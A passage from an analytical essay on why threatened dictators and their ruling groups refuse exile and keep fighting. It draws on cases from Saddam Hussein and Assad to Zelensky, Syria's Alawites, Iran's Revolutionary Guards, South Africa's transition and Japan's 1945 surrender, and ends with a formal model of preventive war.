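On 17 March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. Saddam refused, and the United States invaded. There had been hints that he might bargain, though his refusal looked like pure defiance. The Spanish newspaper El País later published a record of a February meeting between Bush and Spain's prime minister, José María Aznar. According to the record, Bush said he had heard from the Egyptians that Saddam seemed willing to go if he could take a billion dollars with him. Aznar asked whether exile would come with a guarantee, and Bush said it would not.

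The United Arab Emirates proposed a better deal at an Arab summit on 1 March that would have let Iraq's leaders leave with immunity. The summit did not take it up. Emirati officials said two years later that Saddam had privately accepted. Like the Egyptian message, this account is second-hand, and both governments had reasons to say they had nearly prevented a war.

Even if Saddam was tempted by exile, he probably did not think he had to choose. After studying captured Iraqi records and interviewing his senior officials, US military researchers concluded that he had expected France and Russia to restrain Washington, and any attack to stop short of destroying his regime. He told his FBI interrogator that he had expected a few days of bombing, like the strikes of 1998.

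Hours before the bombing began, Saddam Hussein's son Qusay removed about a billion dollars in cash from the central bank. American troops later found much of it in Baghdad, which suggests that Saddam planned to stay in Iraq. He spent almost nine months in hiding inside the country. When soldiers found him in December 2003, he had a pistol but did not fire it, and he told them he wanted to negotiate. His behavior then is weak evidence of what he wanted in March, but it does not suggest that he preferred death to captivity. Overconfidence and well-founded distrust are enough to explain his refusal without appealing to ideology.

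### Khamenei's reported plan for Moscow

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader from 1989, seemed much more likely to be driven by a cause. He was a cleric who governed in the name of a revolution and praised martyrdom. Yet in January 2026, during large protests, The Times of London reported that he had a plan to flee to Moscow with his family and a few aides if his security forces deserted or stopped obeying orders. The newspaper relied on an intelligence report and unnamed sources. The opening attacks of the US-Israeli war on Iran killed him in Tehran on 28 February, and his regime fought on.

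If the reported plan to flee was real, Khamenei cared considerably about his own survival. However, Iran's enemies had good reason to spread such a story whether or not it was true, because soldiers are less willing to die for a leader who is preparing to flee. His death in Tehran does not disprove the story. The plan depended on a collapse of the security forces, which had not happened, and a sudden attack gave him no chance to accept or refuse exile. He may have stayed in the capital as war approached out of conviction, or because he trusted his guards and shelters.

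Assad's career is a reason to take such plans seriously. Krcmaric's *The Justice Dilemma* mentions reports from December 2012 that Assad was looking for a way out as rebels pushed towards Damascus. He stayed and fought for another twelve years, and many observers would have called him immovable. When his army collapsed in December 2024, he fled to Russia. He had presumably valued his life all along, and left only when staying was hopeless.

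### Zelensky stayed on principle

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days and offered to help President Volodymyr Zelensky leave. The Associated Press, citing one unnamed American official, reported that he replied that he needed ammunition, not a ride. The Washington Post's fact-checker later could not confirm that he said this. But on 25 February he filmed himself with his senior officials in the street outside his office. He also said that Russia had marked him as its first target and his family as its second, and that his family was still in Ukraine.

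Distrust explains very little of his refusal, because the United States could have protected him and no court was looking for him. He also seems to have understood the danger, since unnamed officials told reporters that he had warned European leaders they might not see him alive again. He is the only one of the four leaders whose refusal clearly came from putting something else above his own safety.

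His choice was also reasonable. The values in the model are whatever the leader cares about, and for Zelensky giving up meant Russian control of Ukraine, however comfortable his own life abroad. Staying probably also raised the chance of success, because officers and officials watch whether their president leaves before deciding whether to go. When President Ashraf Ghani of Afghanistan fled Kabul in August 2021, the Taliban took the city the same day, though his government was already collapsing. Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks of the invasion. Zelensky could not have known this would happen, but he did not need good odds to justify staying, because most Ukrainians wanted to resist and surrender would have harmed them so much.

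Caring little about personal safety is therefore not a defect in itself. Whether it is admirable depends on the cause and on who suffers for it. A safe exit that a leader trusts and takes can also do harm. If Zelensky had accepted the offer, his exit would have helped the invader.

### Exile after Pinochet's arrest

Explaining why a particular leader refused exile requires guessing what that leader was thinking. Krcmaric's finding about exile after Pinochet's arrest in 1998 covers many leaders, and it suggests that many of the culpable ones stayed in power because they distrusted the offer of exile rather than out of conviction.

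Krcmaric's working paper, *The Price of Justice*, estimates the chance that a leader goes into exile in a given year. Each observation is one leader in one year, with 5,257 from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. Krcmaric counts a leader as culpable from the year his government begins a campaign that deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group. The estimates account for the intensity of any civil war, attempts to overthrow the government, the country's voting record at the United Nations and whether it is a democracy.

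The sixfold gap that opened after 1998 came almost entirely from a change in the culpable leaders' rate of exile. The rate for other leaders barely moved, so exile had not simply become less common for everyone. Krcmaric also tested for the sharpest break in the culpable leaders' rate without specifying a date in advance, and found it in 1997, the last year before the arrest.

Charles Taylor's case shows why such leaders might doubt a promise of safety. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 for asylum in Nigeria, whose president publicly said he would not surrender Taylor to an international court. Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, then pressed Nigeria to hand him over. President Bush refused to meet the Nigerian president until Taylor was in custody. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and he received a fifty-year sentence. A host gains little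 from sheltering a former ruler, so moderate pressure can end the protection. A promise not to prosecute is also hard to believe, because courts can bring charges after the leader has given up his army.

Krcmaric's book adds that since 1998 a civil war has been about half as likely to end while a culpable leader is in power. This fits the idea that leaders without a safe exit fight on, but the enemies of leaders who have killed many civilians may also be less willing to settle.

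Exile is rare, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Within the working paper's margin of error, culpable leaders could be anywhere from about one and a half times to more than forty times less likely to leave. Krcmaric also observes only what leaders did, and has to infer what they believed from the timing. Governments signed the treaty creating the ICC in the same year as Pinochet's arrest. The working paper gave the treaty little weight because the court has no police, whereas the book treats it as one of two turning points. The end of the Cold War could also explain the change, since the superpowers lost much of their reason to shelter old clients. Krcmaric found no gap between culpable and other leaders in 1989–1997 either, but there were few exiles in that short period, so a real gap could easily have gone undetected.

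Selection is a more serious problem for this question. Leaders who ordered mass killings after 1998 knew they might lose their refuge by doing so. They may have been unusually committed or reckless, in which case low w, rather than distrust, would explain why they stayed. The book reports that leaders are now over six times less likely to begin mass killings, so those who still do may well be an unusual group. Krcmaric looked for hidden traits that might drive both the killings and the refusal to leave, and found no significant sign of them. That result is reassuring but not decisive, because there are so few exiles to study.

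*The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) uses a separate data set to plot the human rights records of 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014. If brutal leaders had stopped leaving, the exiles after the late 1990s should have had better records, but the plot shows no such shift. However, its five-point scale measures general repression, which can be severe without mass killing. The plot also omits leaders who stayed, so it cannot show how likely a brutal leader was to leave. It therefore gives more reason to doubt that the effect is as large as sixfold than to doubt that it exists.

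### How often exile has worked

Exile has been a common way out. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go*, by Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, who also built the Leaders in Exile data set, found that 52 countries had hosted at least one exiled dictator since 1946. The United States, Britain, Russia, Argentina and France had each taken at least five. The paper also found that exile has become less common, both in number and as a share of the dictators who lose power. The study by Kubota and colleagues includes 91 leaders, or about two a year.

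Most of those 91 were physically safe. Only two, Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, were assassinated in exile. Prosecutors at home pursued about a third of the 91, and about a third had to change host country. Fifty-three (58%) eventually went home, and about one in five of those became head of state again. *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025) therefore argues that scholars should stop grouping exile with prison and execution.

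Even a leader driven by a cause may accept exile if they expect to come back. Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus fled a coup in July 1974, campaigned against the new rulers from abroad and was president again five months later. The possibility of a return also worries the governments that arrange exits. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *I'll Be Back*, found that exiled leaders are linked to more political instability in their home countries, even compared with cases where the leader was killed. Hosts can respond by banning political activity, as Saudi Arabia did with Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. Such a ban makes exile less attractive to a leader who wants power or a platform, but hardly matters to one who only wants to be safe.

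Careful guarantees can still succeed. In January 2017 Yahya Jammeh, the ruler of Gambia, refused to accept that he had lost an election, and a bloc of West African states threatened to remove him by force. The bloc, the African Union and the United Nations then promised in a joint statement to respect his security and rights, and that no African country would be punished for hosting him. Jammeh left for Equatorial Guinea, which is not a member of the ICC. Because the assurances and the threat came together, it is impossible to tell which persuaded him, but together they made staying seem less possible and leaving seem safer. Maduro faced a much larger force, but he did not believe the threat and did not get the legal protection he asked for.

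### How many refusals are really distrust?

As a rough calculation, suppose domestic opponents force 100 leaders with atrocities on their record from power. If these leaders had fared under the old conditions like those in the Archigos data described earlier, 43 would have gone into exile, 38 would have ended up in prison or dead, and 19 would have escaped punishment. If exile is now six times rarer for such leaders, only about 7 leave, and 36 who would once have gone now stay. Together with the 38, that makes 74 leaders who stay and risk prison or death, about half of them because exile is no longer safe.

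The share is a little over a quarter at the low end of Krcmaric's range, where exile falls by about a third, and only slightly more than half at the high end. The calculation assumes that his results for leaders in office also apply to leaders who are being forced out, which nobody has tested. It also leaves out distrust that existed before 1998, and including it would raise the share. But many of the 38 never refused exile, because they were overthrown in a coup or assassinated before they could choose.

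The remaining refusals include overconfident leaders like Maduro and leaders who could not bear to give up power, so those who put a cause first must be a fairly small group. One in ten of the 74 is a reasonable guess, though the evidence would also fit one in twenty or one in five. Famous cases make such leaders look more common, because historians write much more about rulers who die in their capitals than about those who go into exile. A cornered ruler also has good reason to say he will die for his cause, and both his followers and his enemies like to repeat it. Assad fled Syria in 2024, but if a missile had killed him in 2015, many people would now believe he would never have left.

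Cause-driven leaders are still common enough to matter. Zelensky was one, and Hitler probably was too. Revolutionary and insurgent movements may produce more of them than ordinary politics does, because their leaders have often risked death for years before reaching power. Cause-driven leaders would also make up a larger share of those who refuse exile as exit offers improved. If guarantees became fully believable again, the 36 leaders who now stay because they distrust the offer would leave, and the seven or so cause-driven ones would be nearly a fifth of those who remained.

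## Why do ruling groups fight on when their leader could leave?

When a leader accepts an exile deal, the generals, police chiefs and officials left behind can often keep fighting. Whether they do depends largely on what they expect to happen to them if the regime falls.

### How a group comes to share one fate

A ruler who fears a coup gives the most sensitive posts to people he thinks will stay loyal. They may come from his own sect or region, or be veterans of the revolution that brought him to power. They run the prisons and command the units that fire on crowds, and they get the contracts, import licences and good houses. Opponents can see who holds these posts, and over time they come to blame everyone in the group, including members who gained little.

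Members of a ruling group who expect to suffer if the regime falls have a reason to defend it, even if they despise their leader. Rulers often encourage this fear by drawing more people into their crimes and warning that the enemy will spare nobody. If the ruler goes into exile during a war, the others may become even more afraid, because defeat is then more likely.

The other side could promise to leave the group alone, but that promise is hard to trust because of a commitment problem. The group can bargain only while it has its weapons, and a new government will want it to give them up. Once the group disarms, the new rulers lose little by breaking their word, and their own supporters may be demanding trials, jobs and confiscated land. The group can foresee this and may refuse to disarm. Even sincere rulers may fail to keep their promise because they cannot control the militias that fought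 alongside them.

A rough calculation shows how this looks to one officer. Suppose he values life under a surviving regime at 60. If he deserts and the regime falls, he expects a poor and frightened life worth 15. If he guesses wrong, by fighting for a regime that falls or deserting one that survives, he expects to die, which he values at zero. With s as the chance that the regime survives, he keeps fighting when

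60s > 15(1 − s),

which is true whenever s is above 20%. A group guarantee that he trusted might raise the 15 to 40, and he would then desert at any s below 40%. An exile deal for his leader changes neither the 60 nor the 15.

What other officers do also affects s. While most of them fight, the regime's chances stay good and each has a reason to keep fighting. If enough of them desert to push s below 20%, the rest have a reason to desert too, so an army that the same fear has held together for years can collapse within a week.

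### Punishment when the whole regime falls

Scholars know much more about what happens to fallen dictators than about what happens to their followers. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) catalogues 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and matches them with the Archigos records of leaders' fates. It defines a regime by its rules about who can lead and who influences policy, so a regime can outlive any one ruler. About half of the time, the regime survived the dictator's fall.

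In personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, 69% of leaders went into exile, went to prison or died after losing power, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes. In every kind of regime except military ones, leaders fared worse when the regime fell with them. Geddes and colleagues explain that a leader's former allies decide his fate if the regime survives, but his enemies decide it if the regime collapses.

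What replaced the regime mattered as well. The table gives the share of leaders who escaped all three punishments after their regime fell.

| Type of regime | A new dictatorship followed | Democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Dominant party | 36% | 80% |

Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist rulers fare badly even when democracy follows because they leave behind no professional army or strong party to enforce a promise of immunity. If that is right, their cronies would be exposed too, because they lack the protection that a surviving officer corps can give its own members.

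These figures count exile as a punishment, as Goemans does, and cover only leaders. The regimes that gave way to democracy may also have been less brutal or better placed to bargain, in which case democracy itself would explain less of the result. Geddes and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

Their results suggest when a leader's exit would suit his subordinates. If the regime can survive without him, they may be glad to send an unpopular ruler into exile and keep their posts. But an enemy that wants the whole regime gone gains little from such a deal, and subordinates who expect the regime to collapse without him have strong reason to stop him from leaving.

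### Syria's Alawites before and after Assad

The Alawites, a religious minority with roots in Shia Islam, make up about a tenth of Syria's population. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *Violations against civilans in the coastal and western-central regions* (2025) traces their role in the army to colonial rule, when France recruited them out of proportion to their numbers. By the time Hafez al-Assad, an Alawite, seized power in 1970, they made up an estimated two thirds or more of career soldiers and officers.

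Many Alawites stayed poor and had no say in politics, but other Syrians came to see the whole community as complicit in the regime's repression. After the 2011 uprising, the government of Hafez's son Bashar told Alawites that only it could protect them from annihilation. Extremist rebels who attacked Alawites made the warning easier to believe. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria concluded that many Alawites supported the Assads less out of conviction than because they thought their community's survival required it.

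This fear helped keep the army fighting for thirteen years. Many Sunni conscripts deserted early in the war, while units with mostly Alawite officers held. But fear alone was not enough. By 2015 the army was losing ground, and the regime needed Russian air power and fighters from Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah to survive.

When Syria's government fell in 2024, Bashar al-Assad had a safe exit that the men he left behind lacked. In late November, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December. Among Assad's allies, Russia was busy in Ukraine and Hezbollah had been badly weakened by Israel. Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half on 4 December, but the army was already collapsing. According to Reuters, he told about thirty commanders on his last day in Damascus that Russian help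 was on its way, then flew out without telling even his brother Maher, who commanded one of the army's best divisions.

In the officer's calculation, s had collapsed. The other numbers may have changed too. Years of poverty had made life under the regime worth less, and HTS was promising to protect minorities as it advanced, so desertion may have looked safer. It is hard to say how much each change mattered, since they all happened within a few weeks or had been building up together.

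The new authorities offered a kind of group guarantee. On 9 December they declared an amnesty for conscripts, but the legal position of career officers was less clear. They also opened "settlement centres" where former soldiers and security men could hand in their weapons and regularise their status. Local officials told the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria that 83,000 people did so in Latakia province and 40,000 in Tartus, the two coastal provinces where many Alawites live. Others stayed away because they feared retribution, and some joined new armed groups.

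The guarantee began to fail within weeks. On 23 January 2025 the new security forces raided Fahel, a village where several former senior officers lived. They detained 21 men, 14 of whom died, including some of those officers. Fahel lies near the site of a 2012 massacre that killed at least a hundred people. That month the authorities also formally dissolved the old army and security agencies, which left hundreds of thousands of Alawites without an income.

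On 6 March fighters loyal to the old regime attacked government forces along the coast, reportedly killing more than 200. Government troops, allied factions and armed civilians then killed Alawites in town after town. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria puts the number of people reported killed at about 1,400, mostly civilians and including about 100 women. A Syrian national inquiry counted at least 1,426 dead, including former soldiers who had already settled their status with the new authorities. It identified 298 suspects from military factions and 265 from groups linked to the old regime.

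The killings showed that the Alawites had good reason to be afraid, though they fell well short of the annihilation Assad had predicted. They also showed that a promise can fail without anyone at the top deciding to break it. The UN investigators found a systematic pattern of killing but no evidence of a government plan. Before the attack, the government had only a few hundred security personnel and fewer than 2,000 allied troops in the two coastal provinces. Its reinforcements included factions that had joined the new army only weeks earlier and still acted somewhat independently. Several had long records of abuse.

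The loyalist fighters share the blame for what followed. UN investigators estimate that their groups had at least 2,000 members, a tiny fraction of those who had settled their status. Yet their attack exposed the whole community to revenge, because the men who took revenge did not distinguish armed loyalists from their neighbours.

### Iran after Khamenei

The strikes that killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 also killed many of Iran's senior commanders. They removed him more completely than exile in Moscow would have, but a clerical council appointed his son Mojtaba to replace him. According to Farhadi's *Iran* (2026), the council reportedly acted under pressure from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force founded in 1979 to protect the revolution.

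Keath and Rising (2026) report in *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* that Mojtaba Khamenei filled the top posts with old allies in August. Mohsen Rezaei, who had led the Guards through the war with Iraq in the 1980s, took charge of the national security council. Hossein Taeb returned to the Basij, the Guards' volunteer street force, which he had commanded when it crushed the protests of 2009. On 30 November Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions. Azizi (2026) reports in *Tehran Games* that Rezaei also threatened American bases in Europe and data centres in the Gulf if the war resumed.

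Observers disagree about how much the new leader decides. An analyst whom Farhadi interviewed in June called him a purely decorative figure, while Azizi described him in December as consolidating his power. An offer of exile for him alone would probably achieve little in either case, because either the commanders make the decisions or he makes them but relies on men who would have to stay behind.

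The Guards and the Basij have many deaths to answer for. They played a major part in suppressing the protests of January 2026, and the suppression killed at least 7,000 people, according to The National's *Reza Pahlavi offers regime insiders a role in building a new Iran* (2026). They also know what happened after the 1979 revolution, when, as Geddes and colleagues recall, the new rulers arrested most of the shah's powerful officials who were still in the country.

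In his address of 28 February, as the war began, Trump promised "complete immunity" to Guards, soldiers and police who laid down their weapons, and "certain death" to the rest (Miller Center transcript). This guarantee covered the whole group, but it was weak. Trump did not explain to whom they should surrender or which court would honour the promise. In the same speech he told ordinary Iranians to take over their government once the bombing stopped. Any later prosecutions would therefore have been up to people whom the Guards had been shooting at a few weeks before, and Trump could not bind them to it. Holly Dagres, an analyst at the Washington Institute, observed that neither the United States nor Israel had offered the concrete incentives that high-level defections would need.

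Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, had tried to be more reassuring. He told regime insiders that they could be part of the solution and rejected a purge like the one that followed Saddam Hussein's fall in Iraq. But Iran International's *Exiled prince outlines first 100 days of transition plan* also reports that he wanted trials for those with blood on their hands. That was a reasonable demand, but after January thousands of men could not know whether they would be tried, and Pahlavi had no army or government to enforce his promises.

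Asadzade (2026), in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership in the first weeks of the war. IranWire, a news site run by Iranian exiles, also judged defections minimal.

### Other reasons the Guards held together

Shared fate is one explanation for this cohesion, and ideology is another. Good Authority's *Why Washington keeps misreading Iran* argues that regimes created by mass revolutions inherit networks and commitments that governments created by coups lack. Kadivar (2026), in *Why the Iranian Regime Owns the Streets*, estimates that the regime's base is at least as large as the 13 to 18 million people who voted for hardline candidates in recent presidential elections. More than 25,000 mosque centres help to mobilise it. Supporters filled the streets within hours of the news of Khamenei's death,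 and most of them had no reason to fear prosecution.

Money also matters. Farhadi cites estimates that companies linked to the Guards control roughly half of Iran's oil wealth, and these companies also have large interests in construction and telecommunications. RUSI's *The Real Test for Iran Comes After the War* argues that for parts of the elite, defending the regime means protecting wealth and patronage. Loss of property is already part of what makes a regime shared-fate, but it may be easier to relieve than the fear of execution, since a new government could let commanders keep their companies. Those who profit from smuggling under sanctions would be harder to satisfy, because peace would hurt their business.

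Nationalism probably explains more about the public than about the commanders. Asadzade describes a young woman whom the security forces had beaten at earlier protests, but who joined a pro-government rally because she feared foreigners would occupy or partition Iran. In *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger*, Izadi (2026) reports a survey of 2,667 Iranians that was under way in 2024 when Iran and Israel had their first open military confrontation. Afterwards, the share who strongly opposed political leadership by Guards figures was 35 percentage points lower. Some respondents may have become more cautious about criticising the Guards during a crisis, so the real change in opinion could be smaller.

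Finally, the opposition was weak. The January killings had shattered its organisation inside the country, and Walden (2026) reports in *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* that infighting among exiles grew worse during the war. An officer who wanted to change sides had no rival government to join.

All of these explanations predict that the Guards would stay together, and there is hardly any direct evidence of what senior commanders think in private. Shared fate is probably the main reason the top commanders did not break away, since they would lose the most under almost any successor, but it explains their bargaining less well. President Masoud Pezeshkian would also lose his position if the Islamic Republic fell, yet he wants a negotiated end to the war. People who want the regime to survive can still disagree about whether fighting or compromise is the better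 way to save it. The hardliners have their own reason to distrust a deal. As Keath and Rising note, Iran came under attack twice during talks.

Syria also shows that shared fate is not a complete explanation. Alawite officers had at least as much to fear as Iranian ones, yet their army dissolved in under two weeks. Nobody could stop the rebels advancing on Damascus, while the Guards faced air strikes but no rival army marching on Tehran. Fear of a shared fate gives officers a reason to want the regime to survive, but they also need to believe that fighting can save it.

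### How South Africa reassured white officials and officers

White South Africans, about an eighth of the population in 1990, had good reason to worry about majority rule. They held almost all the senior posts in the army, police and civil service, and had used those posts to enforce apartheid, the country's system of racial rule. Exile for President F. W. de Klerk would not have given them any less reason to worry.

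In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading Communist and an ally of Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC), proposed "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire after some years. He argued that the ANC had not defeated its enemy, and that officials and soldiers who feared for their future could wreck a new government from inside. He therefore proposed sharing power with their party for a time, honouring their contracts and offering amnesty to those who confessed.

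The interim constitution of 1993 included much of this. For up to five years, any party with 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly was entitled to a share of the cabinet, and any party with 80 could name a deputy president. The constitution protected the jobs and pensions of existing civil servants, and its closing passage promised amnesty for politically motivated crimes. De Klerk's National Party won 82 seats in April 1994, and he became a deputy president under Mandela. General Georg Meiring, the last head of the apartheid-era defence force, became the first head of the new one.

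Some Afrikaners wanted more. Constand Viljoen, a retired chief of the defence force, was organising armed resistance in 1993. He decided to contest the election after white militants failed disastrously to prop up the ruler of Bophuthatswana, one of the territories apartheid had set aside for black South Africans. A few days before the vote, the ANC and the government signed an accord with his party that set up a process for considering an Afrikaner homeland. The homeland was never created, but by then his followers were represented in parliament and had little desire for war.

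The settlement also had causes other than the guarantees. Sanctions and debt had hurt the economy, the government could no longer claim to be holding back communism after the Cold War ended, and 69% of white voters had backed negotiations in March 1992, before Slovo published his proposal. But de Klerk had promised those voters that he would secure power-sharing. When families of murdered activists challenged the amnesty law in 1996, the Constitutional Court upheld it, reasoning that people who feared endless revenge might never have agreed to the transition without the promise of amnesty.

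To get amnesty, each applicant had to confess in full to a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. The committee received about 7,000 applications and refused most of them, many from ordinary prisoners whose crimes had no political aim. Few generals applied, and few ever stood trial. Later governments were reluctant to prosecute, which protected senior officers more than the amnesty did, and many victims' families are still angry about it.

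White officials had better reasons to trust the ANC's promises than Alawite officers had to trust HTS. They still ran much of the army and the civil service, and the new government needed both, along with white-owned businesses and their taxes. The parties had also agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution must respect, and the Constitutional Court sent the first draft back in September 1996 because it did not meet all of them. By then the National Party had left the government, almost three years before power-sharing was due to end, and no reprisals followed. The concessions had mattered most in the first months, when officers could still have stopped the transition by force.

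### Japan's emperor and the surrender of 1945

In the summer of 1945, Japan's leaders were determined to save the imperial institution, which most of them considered the foundation of the nation. On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, in which they demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. They promised that disarmed soldiers could go home and that war criminals would face justice, but they did not mention the emperor. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had wanted the declaration to say that Japan could keep a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty, but President Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, removed that passage.

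The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war two days later and invaded Manchuria on 9 August, the day the United States bombed Nagasaki. Japan's six senior leaders met that day and split evenly. Three were willing to surrender if the Allies preserved the imperial house. The war minister and the two chiefs of staff also insisted that Japan disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals, and avoid or at least limit occupation. These extra conditions would have protected the officer corps as well as the throne.

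Emperor Hirohito sided with those who wanted only the one condition. Byrnes's vague reply to the Japanese message placed the emperor's authority under the Allied supreme commander and left the Japanese people to decide their final form of government. Some leaders thought this meant the end of the monarchy, but Hirohito accepted it on 14 August. That night a group of officers seized the palace grounds to stop the surrender. Senior commanders refused to join them, and the coup failed by morning. The war minister, Korechika Anami, who had not backed the plotters either, killed himself. Hirohito then sent imperial princes overseas to make sure army commanders obeyed him.

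Historians disagree about what mattered most. Sadao Asada gives more weight to the atomic bombs, while Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack was the greater shock because it ended Japan's hope that Moscow would mediate. The bombs and the attack came within four days of each other, so no one can separate their effects with confidence. The prospect of keeping the throne was not enough to produce a surrender. In July Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, urged Tokyo to accept unconditional surrender as long as the throne was kept, and his foreign minister refused. By August the leaders had much less hope of a better deal, and the chance of saving the throne gave the emperor and his allies terms they could accept and order others to obey.

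The Americans kept this half-promise largely because it suited them. Japan had millions of soldiers under arms, many of them overseas, and an order from the emperor could stop them fighting far more easily than another campaign could. In January 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, warned Washington that putting Hirohito on trial might require a million troops. Hirohito stayed on the throne, without political power, until he died in 1989. The surrender preserved the throne but did not protect the ministers and generals who had served it, and the Tokyo tribunal sent seven men to the gallows, including the former prime minister Hideki Tojo.

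### Why group guarantees are harder to believe

A host country can keep one family out of its enemies' reach, but nobody can fly about two million Alawites or all of Iran's Revolutionary Guards to Moscow. Most members of a ruling group have to keep living among the people they ruled, who will soon control the police and the courts.

Many more people can also break a promise of safety when it covers a whole community. An exiled ruler's safety depends mainly on his host and anyone who might pressure that host, while a community's depends on every armed faction that might attack it. If 30 factions each have a 98% chance of keeping the promise and act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is only about 55%. Syria's new government had dozens of factions to control, and many were far less reliable than that.

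A promise to protect a community also has to last longer than a promise to protect an exiled ruler, which can end when he dies. Later governments that took no part in the original bargain would have to keep it for the community's children.

A guarantee for a whole group must also deal with members who break the peace. A leader's personal exit has to lapse if the leader gambles on more fighting. If a group's guarantee lapsed in the same way, people who kept the peace would be punished for what a few fighters did, and would have no reason to go on keeping it. For the guarantee to work, those who take up arms must be punished while everyone else stays protected. That takes disciplined police and courts, which a country rarely has just after a regime falls.

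Ruling groups tend to trust arrangements that leave them some power of their own, such as posts in the army, seats in the cabinet or a court that can overrule the new government. Foreign troops can serve the same purpose if they stay long enough. These arrangements worry the other side, because officers who can defend themselves can also stage a coup. South Africa's negotiators accepted that risk. Syria's new rulers avoided it by dissolving the old army, and when massacres of Alawites began, the Alawites had no forces of their own able to protect them and could not rely on the state to do so.

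## Why do declining states gamble when no leader faces punishment?

A government that fears a rival's growth may start a preventive war even when its leaders are secure in office and nobody has threatened to punish them. The usual examples are Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914 and Japan in 1941, though all three also had other motives.

### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. A common answer is that states bluff about their strength and resolve, and their rivals guess wrong. But Powell points out that some wars begin when little uncertainty remains. Britain became more willing to fight Hitler in 1939 as it grew surer of what he wanted. To explain such wars, Powell develops a 1995 model by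 fellow political scientist James Fearon, in which both sides know everything about each other and still fight.

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year. Both discount the future by a factor d. With d = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth nine tenths as much as the same benefit now, and the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. Whoever wins a war takes the whole benefit from then on. The declining state would win a war today with probability p0, but from next year its chance drops to p1. War costs it c. Fighting now is therefore worth

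p0/(1 − d) − c.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the entire benefit of 1. From next year the rising state will concede no more than the value of fighting, which by then will be lower. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + d[p1/(1 − d) − c].

With d = 0.9, c = 0.5 and p0 = 0.6, war now is worth 5.5. If p1 is 0.2, peace is worth at most 2.35, so the declining state attacks. The value of war equals the most that peace can offer when p1 = 0.55, so a fall of just over five percentage points is enough to cause a war.

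This example illustrates the commitment problem. Without a war, the two states have 10 to share, and the rising state could give the declining state well over 5.5 and still be better off than after a war. But it would have to keep giving up large shares for years after it had become strong enough to stop. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know such a guarantee would then be worthless. Foreseeing the terms it will have to accept later is enough reason for the declining state to gamble, even if it doesn't expect an attack or think its rival unusually greedy.

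Raising the cost of war changes little here. If c is 2 instead of 0.5, the break-even value of p1 falls only from 0.55 to about 0.53. The declining state cannot avoid the cost by waiting, because next year's offer will equal the value of a war minus its cost.

This result assumes that the rising state keeps everything that peace saves. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, and the cost of war then matters much more. If both states are very patient, the declining state is sure to fight when

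Δ(1 − f) > f,

where Δ is the shift in the chance of victory and f is the share of the benefit that a war would destroy for good. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. How dangerous a decline is therefore depends partly on who gains from avoiding the war.

The speed of the decline also matters. If the declining state's chance of victory in the first version falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in ten yearly steps of 0.04, it never prefers to fight, although it ends up just as weak. The rising state has to give it about 91% of the benefit in the first year and less in each later year, but it can hand over each year's share immediately, so the declining state does not have to rely on promises. Powell finds the same pattern in models of coups, civil wars and surprise attacks, where bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than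 the two sides would save by not fighting.

None of these terms includes the leader's own fate. The chances of victory are military, c is a cost to the state, and d measures patience. If a rival offered every minister a safe home abroad, the value of war and of peace would stay the same. Powell also sketches a variant in which domestic politics matters. If winning a war would help the ruling faction stay in power, the faction may prefer war, which gives it a larger share of a smaller total, even where a united state would have kept the peace. In that case, a guarantee might reduce the faction's fear of losing office.

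Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing models of commitment problems fail the historian Geoffrey Blainey's test that any explanation of war must also explain peace. In the model above, a war is a single lottery that one side wins outright. Most real wars end in a settlement between two surviving states, and the model cannot explain why they trust each other when the war ends if they could not before it began.

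### Japan's shrinking oil reserve

In the summer of 1941, Japan had been fighting in China for four years and depended on foreign suppliers for its oil. The University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Reached Following the Imperial Conference of July 2, 1941* commits Japan to building a "coprosperity sphere" in East Asia whatever happens elsewhere. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, the leaders who met before the emperor on July 2 also accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Later that month, Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, from which they could threaten Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

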